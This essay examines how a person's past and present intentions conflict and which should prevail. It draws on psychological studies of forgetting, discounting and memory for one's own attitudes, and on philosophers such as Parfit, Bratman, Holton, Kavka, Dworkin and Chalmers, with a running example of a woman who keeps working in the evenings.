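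Familiar surroundings and distraction both make such mistakes more likely. In Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012), *Whoops, I Did It Again*, 26% of older adults and 10% of younger ones made at least one mistake, and mistakes were most common when both the cue's striking background and the main task stayed the same. *Mechanisms of Forgetting* reports a study of intentions tied to a time, which is closer to Dana's nine o'clock routine. The mistake rate was 40% when people had nothing else to think about and 74% when they were moderately busy. Bugg and Scullin note that forming an if-then plan also increases the risk, and in the experiment they cite, it roughly doubled the share of people who made a mistake.

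When a student presses Q while accepting that the task is over, her present intention conflicts with the link that a single decision created between a cue and a response. She doesn't have two conflicting intentions, because she isn't settled on pressing Q. If she has never pressed it before, she doesn't have a habit either.

Dana might make this kind of mistake by sending a client an invoice that her assistant has already sent. It is a less likely explanation of why she works in the evenings. Möschl and colleagues note that the studies of whether finished intentions fade covered only about three to ten minutes, and that nobody knows how often people carry out finished intentions in daily life. After hundreds of evenings, a habit would explain Dana's behaviour without assuming that a plan can last for years unaided. "I'm going to stop working in the evenings" doesn't mention her old resolution.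 The experiments suggest she could try cancelling that resolution explicitly by deciding, "I no longer answer every client the same day."

### When a reward comes near

A past intention can conflict with a present one even if it is only a few hours old and no old resolution or habit is involved. At breakfast, Dana may intend to keep her evening free, but at nine that evening she may decide she would rather clear her inbox. One explanation is that she values a reward more as it gets closer, with the steepest rise just before it arrives.

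The psychologist James Mazur proposed a formula for this in 1987, based on experiments with pigeons:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what a reward is worth when it arrives, D is how long the person has to wait for it, and V is what it is worth to her now. The constant k sets how quickly waiting reduces the value. If k is 1 per day, a reward one day away is worth half as much as the same reward available immediately.

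Suppose that clearing her inbox on a certain evening would give Dana relief worth 60. If she leaves it alone, she will be rested for a day out with her partner the next day, which is worth 100. With k = 1 per day, the values change like this:

| Time until she could clear the inbox | Relief (60) | Day out (100, one day later) | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 60 / 11 = 5.5 | 100 / 12 = 8.3 | The day out |
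| 1 day | 60 / 2 = 30 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 | The day out |
| Half a day | 60 / 1.5 = 40 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 | Neither |
| None | 60 / 1 = 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 | Relief |

Dana's preference has reversed, although neither reward has changed. The day out is always one day further away than the relief, but that extra day matters much more when the wait is short. Going from 10 days to 11 raises the bottom of the fraction from 11 to 12, while going from no wait to one day doubles it from 1 to 2. If each day of waiting instead took off a fixed share of the value, say 10%, the day out would always be worth one and a half times as much as the relief, so Dana would never switch.

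The reversal also requires a large k, above two-thirds per day for these two rewards. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin Addicts Have Higher Discount Rates for Delayed Rewards than Non-Drug-Using Controls*, estimated an average k of about 0.025 for people addicted to heroin and 0.013 for others. Those estimates are for money, though, and people may be much less patient about relief from an unpleasant feeling.

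Experiments have found such reversals in both pigeons and people. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a short wait. The pigeons took the smaller reward. But when they could commit far enough in advance, most chose an option that left only the larger reward available. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found that office workers chose unhealthy snacks more often when they were about to eat them than when they chose a week ahead.

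Many people don't reverse their choices, however. In Yoram Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015), at least half the participants made the same choice between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one when asked again nearer the time. Among those who changed their minds, about half didn't show the special preference for immediate rewards that the formula predicts. So even if Dana changes her mind at nine, the formula may not explain why.

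The formula describes preferences, which aren't yet intentions. If Dana decides at nine to work tonight, her new intention conflicts with one she held earlier. If she still means to stop but opens the laptop anyway, her intention conflicts with a desire. Neither conflict requires a habit. To test whether a reversed preference or a habit is responsible, she could set her mail program to hold new messages until the next morning. The relief would then come no sooner than the day out, so a reversed preference should disappear, but a habit could still lead her to open the laptop.

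### Misremembering what one used to want

Dana might now say, "I've always wanted my evenings to myself." If she has forgotten how much she once wanted to please her clients, she won't notice any conflict between her old resolution and her new intention. She may then attribute her late nights to her deadlines.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell showed in 1970 that people can lose track of their earlier views within a week. In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, they asked students how much control students should have over the courses a university offers. A week later, the students wrote essays against student control, and some were led to feel they had chosen to do so. The experimenters then asked half the students to give their current opinion and the other half to recall what they had said the week before. The recalled opinions closely resembled the new ones,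 so students whose views had shifted didn't seem to notice the change.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman found the same in a discussion group. For *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), they gave high school students a questionnaire that asked for their views on bussing children to integrate schools racially. Some days later, the students discussed the subject with someone the experimenters had given strong arguments against their view. Many changed their minds, then remembered their original opinion as closer to the new one than it had been, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check the students' memories against the questionnaire. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

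Later research has found similar mistakes over longer periods and on other topics. Gregory Markus reported in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986) that when people tried in 1982 to recall political opinions they had given in 1973, their answers were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their original ones. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams had students read a one-sided text about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Students whose beliefs changed tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

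People can also exaggerate how much they have changed. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who took a study skills course. After the course, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them before it, although their grades hadn't improved as a result. People seem to work out what they used to be like partly from what they are like now and partly from whether they expect to have changed. If Dana has just read a book about recovering from overwork, she may remember having been more devoted to her clients than she was.

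All these experiments tested opinions or self-assessments, and a resolution may be easier to remember because the person acted on it. But if Dana does misremember hers, the mistake hides a conflict that already exists. The conflict could be with a second intention she still has or with a habit that began with an intention. An e-mail from the year she started the business would be better evidence of what she resolved than her memory is, but it couldn't show whether she still goes to the laptop because of the intention or out of habit.

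## Should the past or the present intention prevail?

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

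Dana's conflict is smaller but has the same form. She intended one thing years ago and intends another now. She wants to know which intention to act on, and her partner wants to know which one to help her with.

### Is the older man the same person?

Parfit thinks that a person of sound mind can normally release someone from a promise made to him. A man who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't release the friend by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgment. But we can suppose that the older nobleman's judgment is clear. If his wife still can't accept that he has released her, Parfit says, it must be because she thinks that in some sense he isn't the man she made the promise to.

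Parfit explains that sense by comparing people with nations. Whether a nation survived a conquest depends on how much of its people and political system carried on, and there is no further fact to find out. He thinks a person's survival likewise consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which vary in strength. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier self and a later self. The wife may then believe that the young man she married is gone and that nobody can release her.

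Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the young man is disposing of land his later self will inherit, although Parfit thinks a self can't bind later selves by its promises. His wife has lived through the same years, so if those years produced a new husband, they may also have produced a new wife, who promised nothing. The husband has also kept many of his memories and traits, so he should keep some power to release her from the promise. Parfit could reply that the promise binds only the wife. That would explain why she refuses, but not what right the young man had to the older man's land.

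Parfit's idea gives no reason to favour the past intention when a person makes a resolution only to herself. If Dana is still the person who founded the business, she can release herself from answering every client the same day. If she has changed so much that the founder was an earlier self, that self couldn't bind her. (A promise to her clients is different, because on the ordinary view only they can release her from it.) So any authority the earlier intention has must come from something other than who made it.

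### Plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman thinks the authority of a past intention comes from what intentions do for people with limited time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why anyone forms intentions about the future instead of deciding when the moment arrives. He answers that deliberation is slow, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and that people need to coordinate their own activities and coordinate with one another.

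He gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is only partial, so he still has to decide how to reach the airport, and his other plans limit his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he compares a cab with a bus. He doesn't have to ask whether to fly home, because he already intends to.

If he reopened that question every hour, the plan would be useless. Bratman therefore holds that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after thinking again. Suppose Dana has planned an evening at the theatre, but the tickets cost more than she expected. On a scale of what she wants, going to a concert instead would leave her better off by 5, but reconsidering the evening and rearranging it with her partner would leave her worse off by 8. She does better to buy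 the tickets. If the concert would leave her better off by 20, she should reconsider.

Nobody can make this calculation every time, because making it is already a way of reconsidering. People rely instead on habits of noticing when an intention deserves reconsidering, and Bratman calls such habits reasonable if they serve a person well enough in the long run. Part of the benefit is social, since a friend will make more effort to meet Dana for lunch if Dana rarely cancels.

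This can be taken too far. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some moral theorists of "superstitious rule-worship" for keeping to a useful rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman tries to avoid the same mistake about habits. He thinks someone should reconsider when it is obvious to her that she would gain by it, even allowing for the trouble involved, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment.

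His argument deals mainly with people whose beliefs have changed while their basic desires have stayed the same. That covers part of Dana's story. When she took on a client in another time zone, whose messages arrive at eight, she learned something about what same-day answers would demand of her, so she had reason to reconsider. The nobleman may have learned nothing, but he wants different things, and reconsidering takes little effort when an estate is at stake. On Bratman's account, the case for keeping his old plan is strongest if other people have come to depend on it, for instance if peasants have turned down work elsewhere because they expect the land.

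### Changing one's mind or giving in

Dana's intention at breakfast to leave the laptop closed is a different kind of plan, because she forms it knowing she will want to open the laptop at nine. Richard Holton calls this kind of intention a resolution in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* A resolution is meant partly to withstand desires that the person expects to have later.

Philosophers have usually defined weakness of will as acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Holton instead defines it as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. He imagines a man who agrees that he should give up meat but has never intended to, and cheerfully admits it. The man is inconsistent, but Holton doesn't think we would call him weak-willed. We would if he had repeatedly vowed to stop eating meat and kept giving in.

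The word "unreasonably" matters because some revisions are reasonable. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one should drink, because keeping the resolution would be stubborn. It is also not weak to revise a resolution because one now thinks it rested on a mistake, unless the desire itself produced that thought. So if Dana decides at nine that tonight is an exception because a client's website has crashed, she may be changing her mind. But if she finds an exception every night, and only after sitting down near the laptop, she is probably giving in.

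Other philosophers doubt that resolutions can do this. Temptation often changes what a person thinks best as well as what she wants. The same act can then look rational given her present beliefs and desires but irrational given her resolution (Bales and Handfield 2021). In a later book, Holton describes a resolution as an intention plus a second intention not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can overcome the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that even independent reasons for the second intention won't be enough, because a tempted person finds her reasons for giving in so vivid.

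These objections mainly concern whether a resolution will work. It could still be the right one to follow, and Bratman has proposed a test of whether it is. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person should stick to her resolution if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad she had and would regret it if she hadn't. Suppose Dana's wish to work at nine is one of the temporary preference reversals that a nearby reward can produce. The next morning, on a day out with her partner, she will be glad if she left the laptop closed and sorry if she stayed up with it. By this test, the intention she formed at breakfast should prevail.

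The test gives the opposite result for the nobleman. If he sticks to his plan, he will end up with neither land nor socialist ideals, and he will probably wish he had kept the estate. But as a young man he would have said that this regret was exactly the corruption he feared. Bratman's test relies on the person's later judgment, so it can't show that later judgment deserves more trust than earlier judgment. It works well for Dana because her views at breakfast and the next morning agree, and only her view at nine differs.

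Holton argues that people keep resolutions by using willpower, which he thinks tires like a muscle. Some of the experiments he relies on are now in doubt. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested for this kind of tiring in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero (*d* = 0.04). Carruthers accepts that people differ in willpower, but thinks that much of what we attribute to it is skill at changing the situation or directing attention elsewhere. Dana may do better to put the laptop in a cupboard than to sit beside it and resist.

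### Can deciding create a reason?

The view that an earlier intention should carry weight faces a more basic difficulty. Suppose Dana has a slightly better reason to rest tonight than to rearrange her bookshelf, but decides to rearrange it. If deciding gave her a new reason to rearrange it, her reasons for doing so could now outweigh her reason to rest, and she ought to do what a minute ago she ought not to do. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

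Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think it does. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think intentions make such a difference only as tie-breakers, when the person has good enough reason for each of several options. Bratman and John Broome reject both positions because both allow bootstrapping. Piller (2013) criticises this objection in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, arguing that one of Broome's parallel arguments about beliefs works only if we assume from the start that nothing counts as evidence unless the person knows it.

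In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that intentions matter because rationality requires a person's states of mind to fit together. If Dana intends to have free evenings and believes she must turn off her notifications to get them, she is inconsistent unless she intends to turn them off. This doesn't show that she has any reason to turn them off, because the free evenings might be a bad idea. She can also become consistent by giving up her intention to have free evenings.

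This avoids bootstrapping, but it gives little reason to favour the earlier intention. If Dana can meet the demand by dropping either intention, consistency doesn't determine which one she should drop. Protecting the earlier intention requires a demand that applies over time. A modest version is that an intention should last until the person reconsiders it. Bratman goes further in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), counting stability over time among the norms that guide planning agents, alongside consistency and finding the means to one's ends.

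We can still ask why the person who has to act should defer to the person who planned. Hinchman (2017) thinks the answer involves narrative. When someone commits herself to a plan, she expects her later self to be "swept along" by understanding her life as part of the same story. This might explain why Dana finishes a project she began with enthusiasm. It is less help to the nobleman's wife, because her husband no longer sees himself in the young man's story.

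Holton gives a neater answer by separating reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He describes a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. Smoking this morning seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today, but reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week. Only the resolution differs, so this looks like bootstrapping, in which she creates a reason to act just by resolving to. Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the craving prompts her to. Once she has reopened it, her resolution is just one consideration among many and may not be decisive.

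He compares this with living under a perverse god who punishes correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division. Refusing to reconsider is like the second option. It protects Dana only until she starts weighing up whether to work tonight, and she has usually started by nine.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm.

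| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Midnight | A reliable brain scanner detects whether she intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon |
| By 10 a.m. | If she had the intention, the million dollars is in her account, and she knows it |
| Afternoon | She may drink the toxin or not, and keeps the money either way |

Her first plan is to intend to drink the toxin, collect the million, and then change her mind. But if that is her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. So she decides that she had better really drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. Then she notices that drinking it can't earn her anything, because by the afternoon the money will have arrived or it won't have. She will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Knowing this at midnight, she can't see how to intend to drink it.

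She could give herself a reason to drink the toxin by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't, but the contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. All she can do is tell herself firmly "I will drink that toxin", which isn't the same as intending to drink it.

Kavka concludes that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe. The woman would gain a million dollars by having the intention, but she has no reason to carry it out.

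Edward McClennen disagrees. He recommends being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention and then drinks the toxin, because people with a general policy of sticking to such plans would win the money. Bratman replies that in the afternoon it will be obvious to her that drinking is pointless, and a policy's usefulness doesn't excuse following it when that is obvious. (He suggests that an engineer designing an artificial planner might reasonably build in McClennen's policy, since the engineer would only have to justify the design as a whole.)

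Holton again separates whether she should reconsider from what she should decide if she does. If she reconsiders in the afternoon, she should certainly decide not to drink. Whether she should reconsider is less clear, because her resolution was supposed to help her face the illness, but the money has already made the resolution pointless. He thinks that if toxin offers were common, parents would sensibly teach their children never to reconsider in such cases. He sees something like this in ordinary cooperation. If a neighbour helps Dana move house because she has agreed to help him next week, she gains nothing more for herself by helping him in return. But if people generally reconsidered at that point, nobody would help first.

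The puzzle helps to show what Dana's breakfast resolution has in its favour. Her reason for leaving the laptop closed is to be rested tomorrow, and at nine that reason still holds. If she made the resolution only to end an argument with her partner, it had served that purpose by the time they finished breakfast. Her partner's reliance on it might still give her a reason to keep it, but the past usefulness of having the intention doesn't.

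### Instructions for psychiatric treatment

Some people with recurring mental illness write instructions, while they are well, for doctors to follow during a later episode even if they object at the time. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that doctors should admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings. This is called a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It goes further than an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, which may only record which drugs she prefers and whom to call.

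In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people in the UK with bipolar disorder what they thought of the idea. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 82% were in favour. Of these, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Another 12% of the 565 were against, some because they rejected that description of their illness and some because they feared for their human rights. The rest were undecided. The 82% may be too high for patients in general, because the respondents had chosen to take part in the survey and about 370 others who completed it didn't give a written view on this question.

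Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) interviewed about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities. Depending on the city, 66% to 77% said they would like to make an advance directive if someone helped them, but only 4% to 13% had made one. Such help seems to reduce compulsory admissions. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), 394 people with severe mental illness either received help from a trained peer to write a directive or had the usual care. Over the next year, 27% of the first group were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 40% of the second. But most of these were ordinary directives, so the trial doesn't show what happens when doctors enforce one against a patient's objections.

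Surveys of people who are well also ask only one of the two parties to the conflict. Asking patients after someone has overruled them would be more informative. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) asked patients in 11 European countries whom doctors had admitted against their will, though not because of a directive. Depending on the country, between 39% and 71% thought a month later that the admission had been right, and between 46% and 86% thought so after three months. Many patients therefore do come to agree with the decision, as Bratman's test requires, but a large minority don't. A woman who has been overruled before and was glad afterwards has much better grounds for binding herself than one who only expects to be glad.

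### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Someone with advanced dementia will never recover and say whether her earlier instructions were right. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, repeatedly painted much the same picture, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

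Dworkin thinks respecting Margo's autonomy means following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good by her own standards. Margo can still enjoy things, but he thinks she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the last view she formed still applies. He accepts that there may be other good reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but says treating her would violate her autonomy.

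Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't live by a plan for their whole life and may care more about how each day goes. Margo may also have signed the document with a mistaken idea of dementia, expecting misery rather than the contentment she has. Unlike a competent patient, she can't discover such a mistake and change her instructions, so Dresser would have doctors consider how her life is for her now.

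Part of Dworkin's case depends on how much Margo has lost. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that some people with Alzheimer's who can no longer plan still value things, meaning that they would think it a mistake to stop caring about them. If Margo is like this, her present wishes have some of the authority that Dworkin gives only to her earlier ones.

Patients don't agree about this either. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 people on kidney dialysis to imagine that they had developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and to say how much freedom doctors and relatives should have to override their instructions if that seemed best for the patient. Of the 150, 39% said none and 31% said complete freedom. The study is old and small, but it suggests that anyone writing such instructions should say how strictly others ought to follow them.

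Dutch courts have ruled on a harsher version of Margo's case. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with dementia who had asked in writing for euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. She had also written that she wanted to choose the moment herself, and by 2016 she gave conflicting answers about whether she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and her relatives held her when she moved during the injection. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may act on an earlier written request from someone whose dementia has left her unable to express her will.

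### What favours each side

New information usually favours the present intention, because the person now knows what she knew when she planned, and more. This assumes that she hasn't forgotten her original reasons and didn't go looking for an excuse. A temptation she predicted favours the earlier intention, as long as her reasons for the earlier intention still hold and she can expect to agree with it again once the temptation has passed.

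A change of values is harder to judge. If the nobleman remembers why he wanted to give away the land and rejects those reasons after thinking about them, his present intention has the better claim to direct his life, though his wife may still feel some obligation to keep her promise. If he avoids thinking about the peasants because he has grown used to the income, his new view looks more like the temptation he predicted. His wife could reasonably ask him to explain what was wrong with his old ideals before she signs anything.

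When someone has lost the capacity to decide, her earlier instructions are the best guide if she is likely to recover and has approved of similar treatment before. They deserve less weight if she will never recover, if she wrote them with little idea of what her condition would be like, or if following them would end a life she now enjoys.

Dana has all her faculties and must deal with two earlier intentions. The founder's resolution should give way, because she has learned what she gives up by keeping it, her priorities have changed, and she owes her clients only fair notice that answers will come the next morning. The intention she forms at breakfast should normally prevail over the decision she makes at nine, because she anticipated that decision. But if she also thinks, on a Saturday with no messages waiting, that she would rather spend her evenings working, her partner should stop hiding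 the laptop.

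## Should "goal" be split into three?

If Dana and her partner had separate words for the different senses of "goal", they might have nothing to argue about. William James described a similar argument in 1907, about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel, on the trunk, moves so that the tree is always between them. He goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people have said which meaning they intend, they have nothing left to dispute.

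### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, recommends banning the disputed word and seeing what the two sides can still disagree about. They have to give up close synonyms too, so Dana and her partner must manage without "aim", "purpose" and "what you're really after". If they can't state any remaining disagreement, the dispute was only about the word. (Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic that nobody can state the issue without them, as in a language whose only moral word was "good".)

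| Statement without "goal" | Her partner | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On most evenings, Dana works until every client has an answer | True | True |
| Dana has said that she will stop | True | True |
| She would work just as late in a month with no deadlines | True | False |
| She would sooner let her partner down than a client | True | False |

If they had only the top two statements to discuss, they would agree about everything. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. They really do disagree about the bottom two statements, but those may not be what the argument was about. Chalmers suggests checking whether settling the new question, either way, would also settle the old one.

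Suppose Dana looks through her calendar and concedes that she would work just as late with no deadlines. She might still say, "but that isn't my goal, it's a bad habit". If so, they weren't arguing about the deadlines. If she would drop her claim about her goal only if she admitted that she puts clients before her partner, then they disagree about whether she does that, and they could have discussed it directly.

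Chalmers proposes answering "what is X?" questions by replacing the word with two new ones. In an argument about free will, one side might use "freedom-1" for the ability to do what one wants, and the other "freedom-2" for being the ultimate source of one's choices. They may then agree about who has each kind of freedom, or find that they disagree about which kind moral responsibility requires. Dana and her partner could call the outcome of her behaviour "goal-1" and what she says she intends "goal-2". They would agree that goal-1 is answered clients and goal-2 is free evenings, and could then discuss which goal her partner should plan around.

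Finding out what "goal" properly means wouldn't do this for them. Chalmers points out that an argument can be just as pointless when the whole community uses the word one way and one of the speakers is mistaken about its meaning.

He also accepts that words sometimes matter. Whether an act counts as murder decides what a court does, and calling something torture changes how people feel about it. The word "goal" can have a milder effect of this kind. If her partner says that pleasing clients is her *real* goal, Dana will take it to mean that her talk of free evenings is fake. So their dispute is partly about the word, partly about how she would behave, and partly about whether her partner is accusing her of something.

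### The case for separate words

In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), Scott Alexander describes a similar dispute among people who write about self-control. Under what he calls the Naive Theory, a drunk who says he wants to stop really does want to, but something unconscious takes over his actions. Under the Cynic's Theory, which he associates with the economist Bryan Caplan, the drunk prefers drink to his wife and children, and says otherwise because people judge an unrepentant sinner more harshly.

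Alexander first rules out lying, since people try to cure their own procrastination without telling anybody. If the drunk believes what he says, on both theories his conscious mind produces the words and his unconscious mind produces the drinking. Alexander concludes that the theories differ only about which preference to call "real" and sympathise with. If we had separate words for what the drunk says he wants and what his behaviour tends towards, nobody would need to call either one real. People would still have to decide which to sympathise with, but they could argue about that openly.

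In *Hypocrisy*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban gives a reason to expect such conflicts. He argues that if one unified system produced everything a person says and does, their words and actions would match. He thinks that brains instead consist of specialised systems, some of which work against each other, so it is a mistake to look for a single source of both. If he is right, "what is Dana's goal?" may have no single answer, just as "how warm is the house?" has none when the kitchen is hot and the bedroom is freezing. But a mismatch doesn't by itself show that separate systems are at work, since a poker player who bluffs says one thing and does another as part of a single plan.

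Separate words would also make some bad arguments easier to spot. The sceptic infers from Dana's false excuse that she can't tell us what her own goals are. This argument starts with what caused one action and ends with a conclusion about what she intends, and the shift is easy to miss because "goal" covers both.

### The case for one word

The three senses of "goal" usually coincide. For example, someone says she is going out for milk, intends to get milk, and comes back with milk. Using three different words for her goal would be tedious, and it would make it harder to see why her remark was useful to anyone who wanted to know what she was doing.

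We also need a common notion of a goal to explain why a person's goal in one sense sometimes differs from her goal in another. To say that Dana failed to do what she intended, we have to compare her intention with her behaviour, which means describing both in terms of the same outcome. The usual explanations of such a failure also mention a represented goal: if she forgot, the goal wasn't active at the time; if she changed her mind, another goal replaced it; and if a habit took over, no represented goal was guiding her.

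Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, builds a theory on this common notion. He treats an intention as one kind of goal, not as a separate sort of mental state. Dana's wish for free evenings starts as a goal. It becomes an intention when she judges that free evenings are possible but won't happen unless she acts, and she chooses this goal over competing ones, makes it fit with her other intentions, and sets aside time or other resources for it. She must also believe that she knows how to achieve it or will find out. On this account, a wish and an intention are stages of the same goal, so giving them unrelated names would hide how one becomes the other.

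People use the word "intention" when they talk about plans for next month, the further purpose behind an action, or doing something intentionally. Anscombe thought it implausible that a word like this was ambiguous just because people used it in different cases. She took the temptation to speak of "different senses" as a sign that we don't yet understand the concept.

Her point may also apply to "goal". A sentence that uses an ambiguous word in two senses at once usually sounds like a joke, as in "the bank is muddy and charges 5% interest". But "Dana has told everyone her goal and never acts on it" sounds normal, although it is about both what she says and what she does.

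This shows how people talk, not how psychologists should classify what they study. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He could call both whales and cod fish without punning, but biologists still had good reason to separate them.

### Where the three labels fail

Even if "goal" should be split, behaviour, stated intention and non-conscious intention may not be the right parts. They are different kinds of thing. Behaviour forms a pattern over weeks or months, a statement is an act that takes a few seconds, and an intention is a state that can last for years. A goal may therefore fit all three headings or none of them.

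| Case | Outcome of her behaviour | Stated intention | Non-conscious intention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana has decided to drop a rude client next month, is well aware of it, and hasn't put it into words even to herself | None yet | None | None |
| Out of habit, she pats the pocket where she used to keep her office keys | None | None | None |
| She works out from her sent mail that she must still mean to answer everyone the same day, says so, and is right | Clients have answers | To answer everyone the same day | To answer everyone the same day |
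| She says "I'm going to stop" only to end an argument, and works from habit | Clients have answers | To stop working in the evenings | None |

The decision about the rude client is a clear case of having a goal, but it doesn't fit any of the three senses. If Carruthers is right that no intention is ever conscious, it counts as a non-conscious intention, but so does every other intention, and the category no longer distinguishes some intentions from others. Patting the pocket doesn't fit either, because it brings nothing about. It resembles Dana's other behaviour only in being a regular movement.

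When she correctly infers her old resolution from her sent mail and mentions it, the intention is both non-conscious and stated. She knows about it from evidence, as a friend might, and it may still guide her at nine o'clock while she thinks about something else. If the labels named three kinds of goal, we would have to count this as two goals, or say that the intention changed kind when she mentioned it.

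Some goals don't show in behaviour. Castelfranchi notes that a person can pursue an outcome by deliberately not interfering. If Dana lets a contract lapse because she wants to be rid of the client, the neighbour sees her do nothing.

The labels mix up what state Dana is in with how anybody finds out about it. It would be clearer to ask whether she represents an outcome she might be after, whether she is settled on it, whether she could report it, and whether she would endorse being moved by it. Nobody can be settled on an outcome without representing it, but otherwise a yes to one question leaves the others largely open.

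### Other ways to divide goals

A commenter on LessWrong distinguished the goals a person experiences, the goals she would set herself on reflection, and the events she tends to produce. The commenter called a mismatch among the three irrationality, and thought that only the events matter when we ask what a machine will do to its surroundings.

Another commenter objected with a thought experiment about two machines that paint everything blue. Someone then installs a button that changes human brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other keeps painting. The machines had produced the same events until then, but the one that pressed the button was evidently pursuing something other than paint on walls. The commenter added that if producing events were enough for having goals, earthquakes would have them too.

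This division includes reflection, which the original three labels leave out. But it classes both a craving and a firm resolution as "experienced", even though Dana may be using the resolution to resist the craving.

Anna Salamon's essay *Urges vs. Goals* (2012) does distinguish these. Urges are concrete emotional pulls, such as the urge to drink a nearby cup of hot cocoa. Goals are what people tell themselves they are aiming at when they deliberate and plan. Salamon compares this with the difference between what people expect and what they say they believe, as when an atheist gets frightened in a haunted house. She thinks stated goals can go wrong in the same way as stated beliefs, and recommends asking what good a goal would do, just as one asks what evidence there is for a belief. In her example, Sheila lives on loans from friends, who stay patient because she insists that she wants a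 job, though she hardly looks for one.

Salamon doesn't think people could get by on urges alone, either. Hardly anyone feels an urge to have a car serviced, so someone without the goal of keeping the car in good order would never do it. But Salamon's division has no place for Dana's old resolution, if it still guides her, because it is neither a concrete pull like the smell of cocoa nor something she tells herself. Salamon also uses "goal" for something that may have no influence on behaviour, while Castelfranchi uses it for something that regulates behaviour, so a reader of Salamon and a reader of Castelfranchi could easily repeat the argument about the squirrel.

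Castelfranchi divides purposeful behaviour by the mechanism that produces it. A person with a true goal compares the outcome she represents with the current situation, notices a gap, and looks for an action to close it. In a conditioned response, the situation triggers an action and an expectation of its result, as when a driver brakes and expects the car to slow down. The response grows stronger whenever the result occurs. A function is an effect that keeps a behaviour going even though the person doesn't represent that effect.

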